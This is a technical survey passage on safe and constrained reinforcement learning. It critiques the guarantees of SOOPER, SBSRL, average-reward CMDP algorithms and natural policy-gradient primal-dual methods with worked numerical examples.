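ActSafe may collect almost no reward while it explores, so its theorem covers only the reward of the final policy. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), pursues reward and information at the same time, which makes it possible to bound cumulative regret. It needs one conservative policy π̂, for example from a simulator or old data. Costs and rewards are discounted by γ.

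At each step t the agent proposes an action a_t and checks whether it could still afford to hand over to π̂ afterwards. The action passes if

c_{<t} + γ^t Q̄_c(x_t, a_t) < b,

where c_{<t} is the discounted cost so far and Q̄_c is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking a_t and following π̂ from then on. If the action fails, π̂ chooses the action instead. A passed test leaves enough of the expected budget for π̂ to finish the episode, so a safe continuation always exists at the next step.

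To avoid searching over all plausible dynamics, SOOPER computes Q̄_c under the mean estimate f̂ and adds λ‖s(z)‖ to the cost of each step. The safety theorem sets

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √p)β/σ,

where C̄ is the larger of C_max and the kernel's upper bound. With γ = 0.99, two state coordinates, β = 10, σ = 0.1 and C̄ = 1, λ is about 24,000. If the budget is 10, the discounted sum of ‖s‖ along the fallback's path must then be below 0.0004, even if π̂ itself costs nothing. This would take about a billion observations near every input on that path. Until then, π̂ acts at the start of every episode.

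The agent trains its own policy in a simulation of the learned dynamics. The simulated episode ends wherever the test would fail, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward π̂ would earn from that point. The agent therefore has an incentive to avoid the fallback when it can safely earn more reward without it. A bonus proportional to ‖s(z)‖ encourages exploration. The simulated problem has no constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning method can solve it.

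The theorems assume Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost, and a known norm bound B. The fallback must meet the constraint under every dynamics that the initial model allows, and there is also a condition on its cost from every state. Under these assumptions, Wendl and colleagues state that every episode is safe with high probability and that

Regret(K) ≤ O( Γ_{K log K}^{7/2} √K ).

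SOOPER's regret bound has a gap because it compares the agent with the best policy whose cost is below b on average, while the agent applies its test to each trajectory separately. For example, suppose γ is close to 0, so that only the first action matters. An action u between 0 and 1 earns reward u² and incurs cost u, and the limit is b = 0.5. A policy that plays values near 0 and near 1 equally often earns almost 0.5 on average and meets the limit on average. SOOPER's test rejects any u of 0.5 or more, so the agent earns at most about 0.25 however well it knows the dynamics, and its regret grows linearly in K. The regret bound therefore needs a further condition, such as that the optimal policy would rarely fail the test under the true dynamics, but the safety guarantee is unaffected.

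Even where the bound holds, its Γ^{7/2} factor makes it weak. For a pendulum, with angle, speed and torque as inputs, a squared exponential kernel gives Γ^{7/2} of order (log K)^{14}. Ignoring constants, the bound then falls below K only after about 10⁶⁰ episodes.

### Sampled dynamics instead of the worst case

Vignola and colleagues replace the search over infinitely many dynamics with a finite list. Their algorithm, SBSRL, works as follows:

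1. Before learning, it draws M functions f¹, …, f^M from the Gaussian process prior.
2. Before each episode, it clips every function to the current confidence band.
3. It picks the policy with the highest reward under f̂, subject to V_c(π, f^m) ≤ b − Δ_ζ for all M functions and to a minimum expected sum of ‖s(z)‖ along the trajectory.
4. When no policy meets both conditions, it stops exploring and returns the best policy that meets the first.

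The minimum on ‖s(z)‖ replaces an exploration bonus. It has no effect when the most rewarding policy is already informative enough, and the agent stops when the minimum becomes impossible to reach.

The safety proof needs only one of the M functions to be within ζ of the true dynamics in every coordinate and at every input. By the inequality for errors in cost, the true cost then exceeds the cost under that function by at most

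Δ_ζ = ζ√p H² C_max/σ,

which is exactly the amount by which the algorithm tightens the limit. Clipping cannot move the close function further from f as long as f is inside the band.

To have such a function in the list with probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem requires

M ≥ log δ / log( 1 − exp(−p(B²/2 + φ(ζ))) ),

where exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a random draw with mean zero stays within ζ of zero at every input. For small probabilities, M is about log(1/δ) · exp(p(B²/2 + φ(ζ))).

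With two coordinates, 100 steps, σ = 0.1, costs of up to 1, and an initial policy that is safe by a margin of 10, ζ must be below 0.00007 to keep the tightening from using up the margin. A draw with unit variance has a probability of about 0.00006 of being that close to zero at any one input. Meeting this condition at a single input already requires M to be about 4 billion for B = 1 and δ = 0.01. If the draw's values at ten inputs are nearly independent, M is about 10⁸⁶. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples gave safe policies in practice. Those runs support checking several models, but the theorem does not cover them.

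The second theorem guarantees that the algorithm stops after a number of episodes proportional to Γ³/ε². The returned policy is within ε of the best policy reachable from the initial safe policies along a continuous path of policies that are all safe by a small margin. Unlike ActSafe's bound, this one does not grow with the number of expansions.

SBSRL with Gaussian processes met the constraint at every iteration on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, over five random seeds. A version that checked only the mean estimate violated the constraint on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that first explored for three or five episodes.

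### When the norm bound is too small

All of these safety proofs rely on f lying inside the band. If the true norm exceeds B, the band may be too narrow, and an unsafe policy can pass the test. In the earlier example, the input has similarity 0.9 to an observed one, and s = 0.44. Ignoring noise, a function with norm 5 can differ from the estimate there by 2.2, but an agent that assumes B = 1 allows for an error of only 0.44. The agent cannot detect this error from its observations, because they are compatible with both norms.

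More data cannot show whether B is large enough, because adding a narrow spike between the inputs the agent has visited can raise the norm arbitrarily without changing any observed value. Choosing a huge B as a precaution makes SBSRL harder to apply. The method needs an initial policy that is safe even if every prediction is off by B√κ(z, z), and with two coordinates, raising B from 1 to 5 multiplies its sample requirement by about 26 billion.

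The norm is also likely to be large where safety matters most. The usual kernel spaces contain only continuous functions, so dynamics with a jump have no finite norm, and a car that hits an obstacle changes speed almost instantly. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan et al., 2025) gives a similar example for controllers. A system that multiplies its state by 0.9999 at each step is stable, but it diverges if the factor is 1.0001, so a tiny change in a parameter has a large effect on the reward.

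Tokmak and colleagues respond by estimating B from data. They study safe Bayesian optimisation, in which the agent tunes a few controller parameters and each trial must earn at least a given reward. The unknown function maps parameters to reward, so the agent learns no dynamics. At each trial, the algorithm generates 1,000 functions that fit the observations up to noise and are random elsewhere. It sorts them by norm, discards some of those with the largest norms and sets B to the largest remaining norm. A recurrent neural network supplies an extra lower limit on B, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

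With the paper's settings, the algorithm may discard nearly 80 of the 1,000 functions, so B is roughly the 92nd percentile of the random norms, or higher if the network's limit requires it. The theorem then guarantees, with 99% confidence, that all trials are safe with probability at least 89%. So even if every assumption holds, about one run in nine may include an unsafe trial.

The printed algorithm also mistakenly prevents B from decreasing, so B would stay at its initial value of ∞. The proof requires that B never increase.

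The guarantee assumes that the norms of the true function and the random functions are drawn independently from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes a prior on the true function and that nobody has access to nature's distribution. Guessing a distribution instead of a single number is an improvement because the estimate can respond to the data, but a function with a rare spike can still have a norm far above those of the random functions.

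Their tests show that the method helps when the assumption is reasonable. It underestimated the norm for two of 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10. This test favours the method, because the functions were random sums of kernels, much like the ones the algorithm generates. On another artificial function with norm 5, the standard algorithm SafeOpt made unsafe trials when it assumed a norm of 1 and missed the optimum when it assumed 25, while the new method stayed safe and found the optimum. The new method also improved two parameters of a controller for a real pendulum in 30 trials, none of them unsafe. Applying the idea to ActSafe, SOOPER or SBSRL would require a credible distribution over whole dynamics functions, which is harder to justify than one over the effect of two controller settings.

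### The neural-network versions

Gaussian processes become impractical with large datasets or image inputs. For harder tasks, all three groups trained an ensemble of neural networks on the same data and used the disagreement among their predictions in place of s. A network has no norm bound B, and disagreement among a few networks does not give a proven confidence band.

| Algorithm | Safety check in the theorem | Safety check in the neural version |
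|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Worst case over all dynamics in the bands | Predicted cost plus a hand-tuned multiple of the disagreement |
| SOOPER | Predicted cost plus λ‖s‖ | Predicted cost plus a multiple of the disagreement |
| SBSRL | Tightened limit for M random functions | Constraint across the members of the ensemble |

As and colleagues tested ActSafe on Safety Gym tasks with camera images as input and a limit of 25 on the total cost of each 1,000-step episode. They considered it impractical to ensure safety with an untrained network, so the agent first collected data for 200,000 of the run's 5 million steps, during which violations did not count. Afterwards, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than three other deep methods, LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. In three further tasks with sparse rewards, it violated the constraint once.

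Some of this safety comes from the optimiser. ActSafe uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the predicted cost approaches the threshold. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with a Lagrangian method, the agent violated the constraint, even though it started with the same data and kept the pessimistic estimates.

Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies under altered dynamics in five simulated tasks, then let SOOPER continue learning under the true dynamics. Over five seeds, SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit in every task. Its reward was at least as high as that of SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and two standard constrained methods whenever those methods met the constraint. SOOPER also learned safely in a cart-pole task with image observations and in a Safety Gym task where the fallback policy had been trained on 2 million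 recorded transitions.

SOOPER and SBSRL also ran on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. SOOPER started with a policy from a simulator and roughly doubled its reward over five runs while meeting the constraint. SBSRL started with recorded drives and took in 45 numbers at each step, including past measurements to compensate for delays. In three runs it improved on its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit, while a version that used only the ensemble's average incurred higher costs. The tests are demanding but few. If each run counts as one trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate per run is 45% after five runs without a violation and 63% after three.

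## Infinite-horizon problems with linear features

Nearly all the algorithms so far learn in episodes and return to a starting state after each one. Some systems never restart. A server assigns jobs to machines around the clock, and a sensor node keeps deciding whether a reading is worth the battery power it takes to send. For such tasks a common objective is the average reward per step over an endless run,

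J_r(π) = lim_{T→∞} (1/T) E[ r(x₁, a₁) + … + r(x_T, a_T) ],

subject to J_g(π) ≥ b, where b is now a threshold per step. The alternative is to discount, so that a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much. Average-reward problems are the harder of the two.

### What the agent loses when episodes end

Without resets, an agent that once enters a poor region with no way back loses reward on every later step, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Regret guarantees therefore require assumptions about how the states connect. A stationary policy chooses actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A problem is ergodic if, under every stationary policy, the agent keeps returning to every state without settling into a fixed cycle. A problem is weakly communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second, ignoring states that the agent eventually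 leaves for good under every policy.

There is also no last step from which to work backwards. The Bellman equation becomes

J_r(π) + q(x, a) = r(x, a) + E[v(x′)], with v(x) = Σ_a π(a | x) q(x, a).

The function v, called the bias, measures how much more or less total reward the agent collects because it starts in x. Its span, sp(v), is the difference between its highest and lowest values. The unknown q appears on both sides of the equation, and there is no final step at which the future value is known to be zero.

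*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) gives a two-state example in which adding a constraint leaves no optimal stationary policy. Staying in state 1 gives utility 1, staying in state 2 gives reward 1, moving between them gives neither, and b = 0.5. The problem is weakly communicating but not ergodic, since an agent that always stays put never visits the other state. A policy that moves with a probability of about 1% per step spends half its time in each state and earns 0.49 on average, with a span of about 49. Moving half as often raises the average to 0.495 and the span to 99. The average can get arbitrarily close to 0.5, but no stationary policy reaches it, because an agent that never moves is stuck in one state.

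The average-reward theorems below for linear features therefore assume that an optimal stationary policy exists and that its average reward and utility do not depend on the starting state. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Sub-linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP*, write that weakly communicating tabular problems are known to satisfy this assumption. This is true for unconstrained problems, but the two-state problem is a counterexample for constrained ones.

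Since there are no episodes, the bounds are in terms of T:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [ J_r* − r(x_t, a_t) ], Violation(T) = Σ_t [ b − g(x_t, a_t) ],

where J_r* is the average reward of the optimal policy. Both sums count what happens in a single run, and the violation is soft. The best possible growth is √T even without a constraint. For linear mixture MDPs, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs* (2021) proves a lower bound of order d√(DT), where the diameter D measures how long it takes to get from one state to another.

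### An optimisation problem nobody can solve efficiently

Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff study linear MDPs and give three algorithms. In all three settings the relevant q functions are linear in the features, so the agent could estimate the weights w_r by regression, with the target

r(x_τ, a_τ) − J_r + v_r(x_{τ+1})

for each past step τ. But J_r is unknown, and v_r depends on both the policy and the weights w_r that the regression is supposed to find.

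The first algorithm makes all of these unknowns variables in one optimisation problem. It looks for weights w_r and w_g, averages J_r and J_g, and a policy π that make J_r as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

- each weight vector solves its own regression, up to a correction of limited size;
- J_g is at least b;
- π is a soft-max policy, with π(a | x) ∝ exp⟨φ(x, a), u⟩ for some vector u of length at most L.

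With high probability the true values satisfy all three, so the J_r that the agent finds is at least the optimal average reward. This optimism leads to

Regret(T) = Õ( sp(v_r*) √(d³T) ) and Violation(T) = Õ( sp(v_g*) √(d³T) ),

where v_r* and v_g* belong to the optimal policy.

The first condition makes the algorithm computationally inefficient. Each weight vector appears on both sides of its regression equation, multiplied on the right by the unknown action probabilities. The solutions of such equations do not in general form a convex set, and Ghosh and colleagues know of no efficient way to solve them while also searching for a policy. The agent solves the problem only about d log T times, each time the determinant of its regression matrix doubles, but even one solution may be infeasible to compute.

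The theorem also requires the optimal policy to be in the soft-max class. When L is finite, policies in this class give every action a positive probability, so the theorem excludes any problem in which the optimal policy never takes some action. The bound depends only logarithmically on L, so L can be large but not infinite.

### Cutting time into blocks

The second algorithm divides the run into T/H blocks of H steps and treats each block as an episode, starting in the state where the previous block ended. It uses the soft-max primal-dual method that Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff had developed for episodic problems.

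To see what this costs, add up the Bellman equation for a policy π over one block:

V_{r,1}^π(x) = H · J_r(π) + v(x) − E[v(x_{H+1})].

The total reward in a block therefore differs from H times the average by at most sp(v). The same is true of utility, so the optimal policy may fall slightly short of Hb in a single block. To keep the optimal policy feasible, the algorithm lowers each block's threshold to Hb − κ, where κ is a constant that depends on the spans.

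The regret then has three parts. Approximating the infinite-horizon problem by blocks adds at most sp(v_r*) per block, or (T/H) sp(v_r*) in total, the same bound that *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses without a constraint. Learning error adds √(d³H²T). This is smaller than in the episodic theorem by a factor of √H, because the dynamics are the same at every step and so one regression can use all the data. Random variation in the rewards adds √(HT).

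Longer blocks shrink the first part and enlarge the second. Leaving out the span, they are equal when

T/H = d^{3/2} H √T, or H = T^{1/4}/d^{3/4}.

Both parts are then of order (dT)^{3/4}, and the third part is smaller. The violation has the same order because the lowered thresholds add up to κT/H. The theorem assumes the Slater condition, with ρ now a margin per step, but does not restrict the form of the optimal policy.

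With ten features and a billion steps, the formula gives blocks of about 32 steps, so even at the end the agent plans only that far ahead. The regret bound is about 32 million, or 3% of T, excluding the span factor and other constants.

### When every policy explores

The third algorithm requires less computation and has bounds of order √T, but it relies on assumptions about the environment that guarantee much of the exploration. It assumes that the effect of the starting state fades at a known rate under every policy, over a mixing time t_mix. It also assumes that every policy covers all directions in feature space, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ is at least σ > 0.

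The agent keeps its policy fixed for an epoch of about d·t_mix/σ steps. It collects many short trajectories, fits linear q functions to their total rewards and utilities, and shifts the policy towards actions with a high composite value. A separate estimate of the average utility updates the dual variable. The result is

Regret(T) = Õ( (1 + 2/ρ) √(t_mix³ T)/σ ),

with a similar bound on the violation. The number of features is hidden in σ, which is at most 1/d when features have length at most 1. For σ = 0.01 and t_mix = 100, the bound falls below T only after ten billion steps, even without the factor for ρ.

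As in the episodic setting, raising the threshold slightly reduces the soft violation to zero for large enough T, without changing the order of the regret.

The assumptions are strong. The two-state problem violates the first, because the state of an agent that always stays put depends forever on where it started. With one feature per state-action pair, the second fails in every tabular problem where some state has more than one action, because a deterministic policy leaves some pairs unvisited. Ghosh and colleagues note that one known policy with good coverage would be enough. *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (2026) does not use linear features and reports √T bounds for actor-critic methods under a condition weaker than ergodicity.

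### Strong duality with an edge missing

Yu, Baek and Lee first prove strong duality for weakly communicating CMDPs, as a first step toward improving on the block algorithm without assuming that every policy explores. The episodic argument relied on a convex set of visiting probabilities. Here, the long-run share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair replaces those probabilities.

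In the two-state problem, an agent that moves from state 1 to state 2 must move back before it can make that move again. The shares that respect this balance form a triangle with corners "always stay in 1", "always stay in 2" and "always move". A stationary policy that starts in state 1 can achieve every point of the triangle except those between the first two corners, where the agent would have to divide its time between the states without ever moving. The achievable set is therefore not convex, and the best feasible point lies between those two corners.

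Yu, Baek and Lee show that in any weakly communicating problem with finitely many states and actions, stationary policies achieve the whole interior of the corresponding shape and all its corners, so they can miss only other boundary points. Points in the interior come arbitrarily close to the best feasible reward, and for any fixed multiplier Y, some corner maximises the Lagrangian. Replacing the full shape with the achievable set therefore changes neither the primal nor the dual optimal value. In the example, both "always stay" corners have a Lagrangian value of 0.5 at Y = 1, which is the reward that no stationary policy attains. The proof does not cover infinite state spaces.

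### Clipping the values

Their algorithm, PD-LSCVI-UCB, applies to linear CMDPs with finitely many states. It also works in blocks, but it uses the fact that the optimal values within a block vary little between states. The algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues allows for values of up to H, which makes its bonuses proportional to H. Yet by the formula for block totals, the optimal reward and utility values, combined at any price up to 2/ρ, differ between states by at most 2C, where

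C = sp(v_r*) + (2/ρ) sp(v_g*).

This does not grow with H. At each step of its backward recursion, the agent therefore replaces every estimate that exceeds the lowest one by more than 2C:

V_h(x) = min{ Ṽ_h(x), min_{x′} Ṽ_h(x′) + 2C }.

Here Ṽ_h is the estimate before clipping. The regression only has to predict differences of up to 2C, so the regret from learning falls from √(d³H²T) to (C + 1)√(d³T), plus a smaller term.

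The agent can act greedily, although greedy policies caused problems in the episodic setting. It estimates only the composite value of reward plus Y times utility, and it updates Y from the utility it receives in the block. Because it doesn't need separate estimates of the reward and utility values, the greedy policy's jumps between actions don't invalidate the covering argument.

The dual variable is now the bottleneck. It changes once per block, and the shortfall in a block can be as large as H, which adds an error of order √(HT)/ρ. The gap between the block problem and the endless one is still about CT/H. Balancing T/H against √(HT) gives H = T^{1/3}, and hence

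Regret(T) = Õ( (C + 2/ρ) T^{2/3} + (C + 1)(√(d³T) + d²T^{1/3}) ).

The violation also grows as T^{2/3}. The proof separates it from the regret using the new duality theorem, which limits how far the regret can fall below zero without a matching violation. For ten features and a billion steps, T^{2/3} and √(d³T) are both one million, while (dT)^{3/4} is 32 million. These figures are multiplied by the spans and ρ, which the agent must know in advance.

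The clipping step requires a lot of computation because the agent must scan every state at every step of every block to find the lowest value. The whole run takes on the order of d²SAT² operations. For the robot with 30 on-off sensors, four actions and ten features, a million steps would require about 4 × 10²³ operations. The running time depends on the number of states even though the regret bound does not, which removes much of the benefit of linear features. For problems without a constraint, an algorithm by Hong and Tewari avoids the scan by taking the minimum over visited states only. Its proof requires the value estimates to change little from one update to the next, which is hard to guarantee when the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint is also changing.

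### Moving the constraint into the state

In September 2026, the team behind PD-POWERS found a way to avoid the changing price in tabular problems. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add the running total of the violation, z, to the state. Each step changes z by b − g(x, a), rounded to a grid with spacing 1/√T. The agent then maximises the reward

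r(x, a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the next total and Φ is a penalty known as a Huber potential. It is zero for z ≤ 0, grows quadratically until z = √T, and then continues as a straight line with slope 2/ρ.

The slope of Φ acts as the Lagrange multiplier. For a million steps and ρ = 0.5, it is 0 while the total violation is negative, 2 at a total violation of 500, and 4 from 1,000 onwards. The multiplier still varies, but it is now a fixed function of the state, so the reward function never changes and the agent can plan for changes in the multiplier. The agent knows how z changes, so it has nothing extra to learn. A purely quadratic penalty would work less well because its slope, and with it the reward per step, could become very large.

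Over the whole run the penalties cancel except for the last, so the total modified reward is the total reward minus Φ(z_{T+1}). With clipping and blocks of √T steps, standard methods for unconstrained problems then give

Regret(T) + Φ(z_{T+1}) ≤ Õ(√T).

Since Φ is never negative, the regret is at most Õ(√T). By strong duality, the regret is also at least about −Y*z_{T+1}, with Y* ≤ 1/ρ. For large z, the penalty rises with slope 2/ρ, which is at least twice Y*, so the final violation is also at most Õ(√T).

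Yu, Bae and Lee describe SA-CVI-UCB as the first efficient algorithm with √T bounds for weakly communicating tabular CMDPs. It needs the same prior knowledge of the spans and ρ as PD-LSCVI-UCB. It estimates transitions by counting visits, and its regret bound is proportional to S²A√T. For the robot with a billion states, the bound would fall below T only after about 10³⁷ steps. Yu, Bae and Lee leave the extension to linear features open.

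| Algorithm | Covers | Regret and violation | Main condition | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single optimisation problem (2023) | Linear features | √(d³T) | Optimal policy is soft-max | No efficient method known |
| Blocks (2023) | Linear features | (dT)^{3/4} | Slater condition | Independent of S |
| Policy-based (2023) | Linear features | √T | Every policy mixes and explores | Independent of S |
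| PD-LSCVI-UCB (May 2026) | Linear features, finitely many states | T^{2/3} | Slater condition, known spans | Scans all states |
| SA-CVI-UCB (September 2026) | Tables only | √T | Slater condition, known spans | Grows as S² |

Yu, Bae and Lee compared several of these methods on a small tabular problem, with ten runs of 32,000 steps. SA-CVI-UCB had lower regret and violation than PD-LSCVI-UCB. The violation of the 2023 block algorithm grew linearly. This suggests that the (dT)^{3/4} rate may take a long time to appear, although a run of this length cannot refute a bound with unspecified constants.

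### Discounted problems with a simulator

Discounting removes most of these difficulties. Each application of the Bellman equation shrinks the error of a value estimate by a factor of γ, so the agent can start from any guess and repeat the update, however the states are connected. But a discounted constraint puts little weight on the distant future. In the two-state problem with γ = 0.99, suppose the agent starts in state 1, leaves it with a probability of just under 1% per step and never returns. Its discounted utility is half the maximum, which meets a threshold of 0.5 per step, but its long-run average utility is zero.

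*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* also removes the need to explore, by giving the agent a simulator that returns a sample next state for any state and action. The paper bounds how many samples the agent needs to find a good policy. The agent first picks about d state-action pairs whose features cover every direction well, and draws an equal number of next states for each pair. It reuses these samples in all later steps.

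The rest is a loop around a solver for ordinary, unconstrained MDPs. In each round:

1. The solver receives the stored samples and the reward r + Yg, and returns a policy.
2. A separate procedure estimates the utility of this policy from the same samples.
3. The agent updates Y from this estimate.

Any solver works if it has an error bound that holds for every reward function of this form. The second step is necessary because the value of a nearly optimal policy for r + Yg can be split in almost any way between reward and utility, as in the problem with actions A and B at Y = 1.

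Suppose that the utility estimates are off by at most f, and that the solver's loss is at most f times the largest possible reward per step. The output is a mixture that picks one of the policies from the loop at random. If the agent lowers the threshold by 2f, the mixture is within 4f of the best reward and violates the constraint by at most 6f. If it instead raises the threshold by 4f, and f ≤ ρ/6, the mixture satisfies the constraint and loses at most 16f/(ρ(1 − γ)) in reward. For a final error of ε, the second option therefore requires f to be smaller by a factor of about ρ(1 − γ). Since the number of samples grows as 1/f², the bounds are

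- Õ( d²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) ) samples if the policy may violate the constraint by up to ε (relaxed feasibility);
- Õ( d²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ρ²) ) samples if it may not violate the constraint at all (strict feasibility).

With ten features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 (1% of the maximum total reward), the first expression is 10 billion. With ρ = 10, the second is a trillion. As with the episodic mixtures, even strict feasibility holds only on average over the random choice of policy.

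The relaxed bound is within a factor of 1/(1 − γ) of the lower bound for unconstrained linear MDPs. An existing algorithm for unconstrained problems removes this factor by choosing state-action pairs according to the variance of the value function. That method does not work in the loop, because every change in Y changes the value function, so the agent would have to draw new samples in each round. For strict feasibility, no lower bound is known in the linear case, and the paper only conjectures that its dependence on d, ε and ρ is optimal.

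## Policy-gradient primal-dual methods and their sample complexity

Most of the algorithms so far estimate values or transitions and derive a policy from the estimates. Deep reinforcement learning usually optimizes the policy directly. A neural network maps the state to action probabilities, and the agent repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that raises expected reward. Theorems about these policy-gradient methods cover a much wider range of policies than soft-max functions of known features, but they only bound the error after a given number of updates or samples, and they rely on assumptions in place of the earlier algorithms' exploration bonuses.

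### The policy gradient and the natural gradient

π_θ denotes a policy with parameters θ. In the tabular case, θ has one entry for each state-action pair, and π_θ(a | x) ∝ exp(θ_{x,a}). A log-linear policy replaces θ_{x,a} with ⟨φ(x, a), θ⟩, and a neural policy replaces it with the output of a network.

The advantage A_r(x, a) = Q_r(x, a) − V_r(x) measures how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in state x. In a discounted problem, the gradient of expected reward is

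∇V_r(π_θ) = (1/(1 − γ)) · E[ A_r(x, a) ∇log π_θ(a | x) ].

The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy visits, with less weight on later visits. The vector ∇log π_θ(a | x), called the score, points in the direction that makes action a more likely. The agent can estimate the policy gradient from its own trajectories, without a model of the transitions.

Plain gradient ascent can be very slow. In the problem with actions A and B, let θ be the log-odds of A, so the agent plays A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^{−θ}). The expected reward is p, and its gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p). If p is 0.001, the gradient is also about 0.001, so a step of size 1 hardly changes the policy, even though only A earns any reward.

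The natural gradient corrects for this by measuring a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. It uses the Fisher information matrix,

F(θ) = E[ ∇log π_θ(a | x) ∇log π_θ(a | x)ᵀ ].

For a small change Δ in the parameters, ½ΔᵀFΔ approximates the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The natural gradient is F†∇V, where F† is the pseudo-inverse of F. In the example, F equals p(1 − p), so the natural gradient of the reward is 1 for every p.

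The agent can find the natural gradient without inverting F, by least-squares regression of the advantages on the scores. The natural gradient equals w/(1 − γ), where w minimises E[(A_r(x, a) − w·∇log π_θ(a | x))²].

### NPG-PD

In 2020, Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, combined the natural gradient with a dual variable. Their method, NPG-PD, repeats two updates:

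θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η₁ F(θ_t)† ∇[ V_r(π_t) + Y_t V_g(π_t) ]

Y_{t+1} = Y_t + η₂ (b − V_g(π_t)), kept between 0 and 2/((1 − γ)ρ).

For a tabular soft-max policy, the policy update becomes

π_{t+1}(a | x) ∝ π_t(a | x) · exp{ η₁ [ A_r(x, a) + Y_t A_g(x, a) ] / (1 − γ) }.

This is the exponential update of OPDOP without the mixing and the exploration bonuses. With exact gradients, η₁ = 2 log A and η₂ = (1 − γ)/√N, Ding and colleagues prove that after N updates

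average reward gap ≤ 4/((1 − γ)²√N),

violation of the average ≤ (1/ρ + 4ρ)/((1 − γ)²√N).

The bounds do not depend on the number of states or actions, although each update requires the exact advantage of every state-action pair. They depend strongly on the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, reducing the reward bound to 1% of the maximum total reward takes 1.6 billion updates.

### Convergence without concavity

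Expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it takes the right action in each of two successive states, which it does with probabilities p and q. Its expected reward is pq. A policy that is always wrong earns 0 and one that is always right earns 1, but the policy halfway between them, with p = q = 1/2, earns 1/4, which is less than their average of 1/2. General methods for nonconcave maximization are guaranteed only to find a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the optimum.

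The proof for NPG-PD avoids this difficulty by comparing π_t with π* on the states that π* visits. Let d* be the distribution of those states, and A_t the advantage of π_t for the composite reward r + Y_t g. By the performance difference lemma, π* beats π_t at the current price by exactly

(1/(1 − γ)) · E_{x∼d*}[ Σ_a π*(a | x) A_t(x, a) ].

Since d* never changes, this expression is linear in the action probabilities of π*. The agent only has to shift probability towards actions with a high advantage in each state. Inserting the exponential update turns the expression into

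(1/η₁) · E_{x∼d*}[ KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) + log Z_t(x) ],

where Z_t(x) is the factor that makes the new probabilities sum to one. The KL terms cancel over the run as in the proof for OPDOP, and the log Z_t terms are also harmless. Divided by η₁, each is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the gain in composite value from that update, and these gains largely cancel because Y changes slowly. The step size η₁ can therefore stay constant while η₂ shrinks. Strong duality then separates the violation from the reward gap, as it did for OPDOP.

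### Fewer parameters than state-action pairs

A policy with few parameters generally leaves an error in the regression, because no w reproduces every advantage. Strong duality can fail too, since the policies in the class need not cover the whole convex set of visiting probabilities. For this case, Ding and colleagues removed the upper cap on Y and bounded the violation without duality. The reward gap still shrinks as N^{−1/2}, but the violation shrinks only as N^{−1/4}. The reward bound also contains the term

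√( M ε_approx / (1 − γ)³ ),

where ε_approx bounds the mean squared regression error. M is the largest ratio between how often π* visits a state-action pair and the probability of that pair under an exploratory starting distribution, from which the agent must be able to start.

This term easily makes the bound useless. With γ = 0.99, M = 1 and ε_approx = 0.01, it equals 100, the maximum total reward. M can also be much larger than 1. The robot with 30 sensors and four actions has about 4.3 billion state-action pairs. If it is equally likely to start from each pair and π* spends 10% of its time on one of them, M is at least about 430 million.

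In the violation bound, the approximation error shrinks with N because an uncapped Lagrange multiplier keeps rising until it pushes the policy towards satisfying the constraint. But the theorem assumes the same ε_approx for every multiplier value. Unless the class fits the utility advantages exactly, the squared error grows roughly with the square of the multiplier, so the assumption becomes harder to meet as the multiplier rises.

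*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) improved the violation rate to N^{−1/2}, up to an approximation error. It also reduced the total number of sampled trajectories needed for an error of ε from about 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁴. The 2020 version requires about 1/ε⁴ updates with 1/ε² trajectories each, while the later version requires 1/ε² updates.

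*Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) reduced the total number of samples to Õ(1/ε²) with an accelerated natural gradient. For ε = 0.01, these three rates give a trillion, 100 million and 10,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

*Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (Naskar and Aggarwal, 2026) explains why so few samples can be enough. Bias (systematic error) in the estimated gradient enters the final bound in full, while the mean squared error is multiplied by the step size, which is of order 1/√N. Noise averages out over many small updates, so the agent can use noisy gradients as long as their bias is small.

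### Assumptions on the policy class, and the error floor

Theorems for general policies with sampled data typically make three assumptions, which Naskar and Aggarwal state as follows:

- The score has bounded length and changes at a bounded rate as θ changes. Soft-max policies with bounded features satisfy this. A Gaussian policy with a learned mean does not, because its score grows with the distance between the sampled action and the mean.
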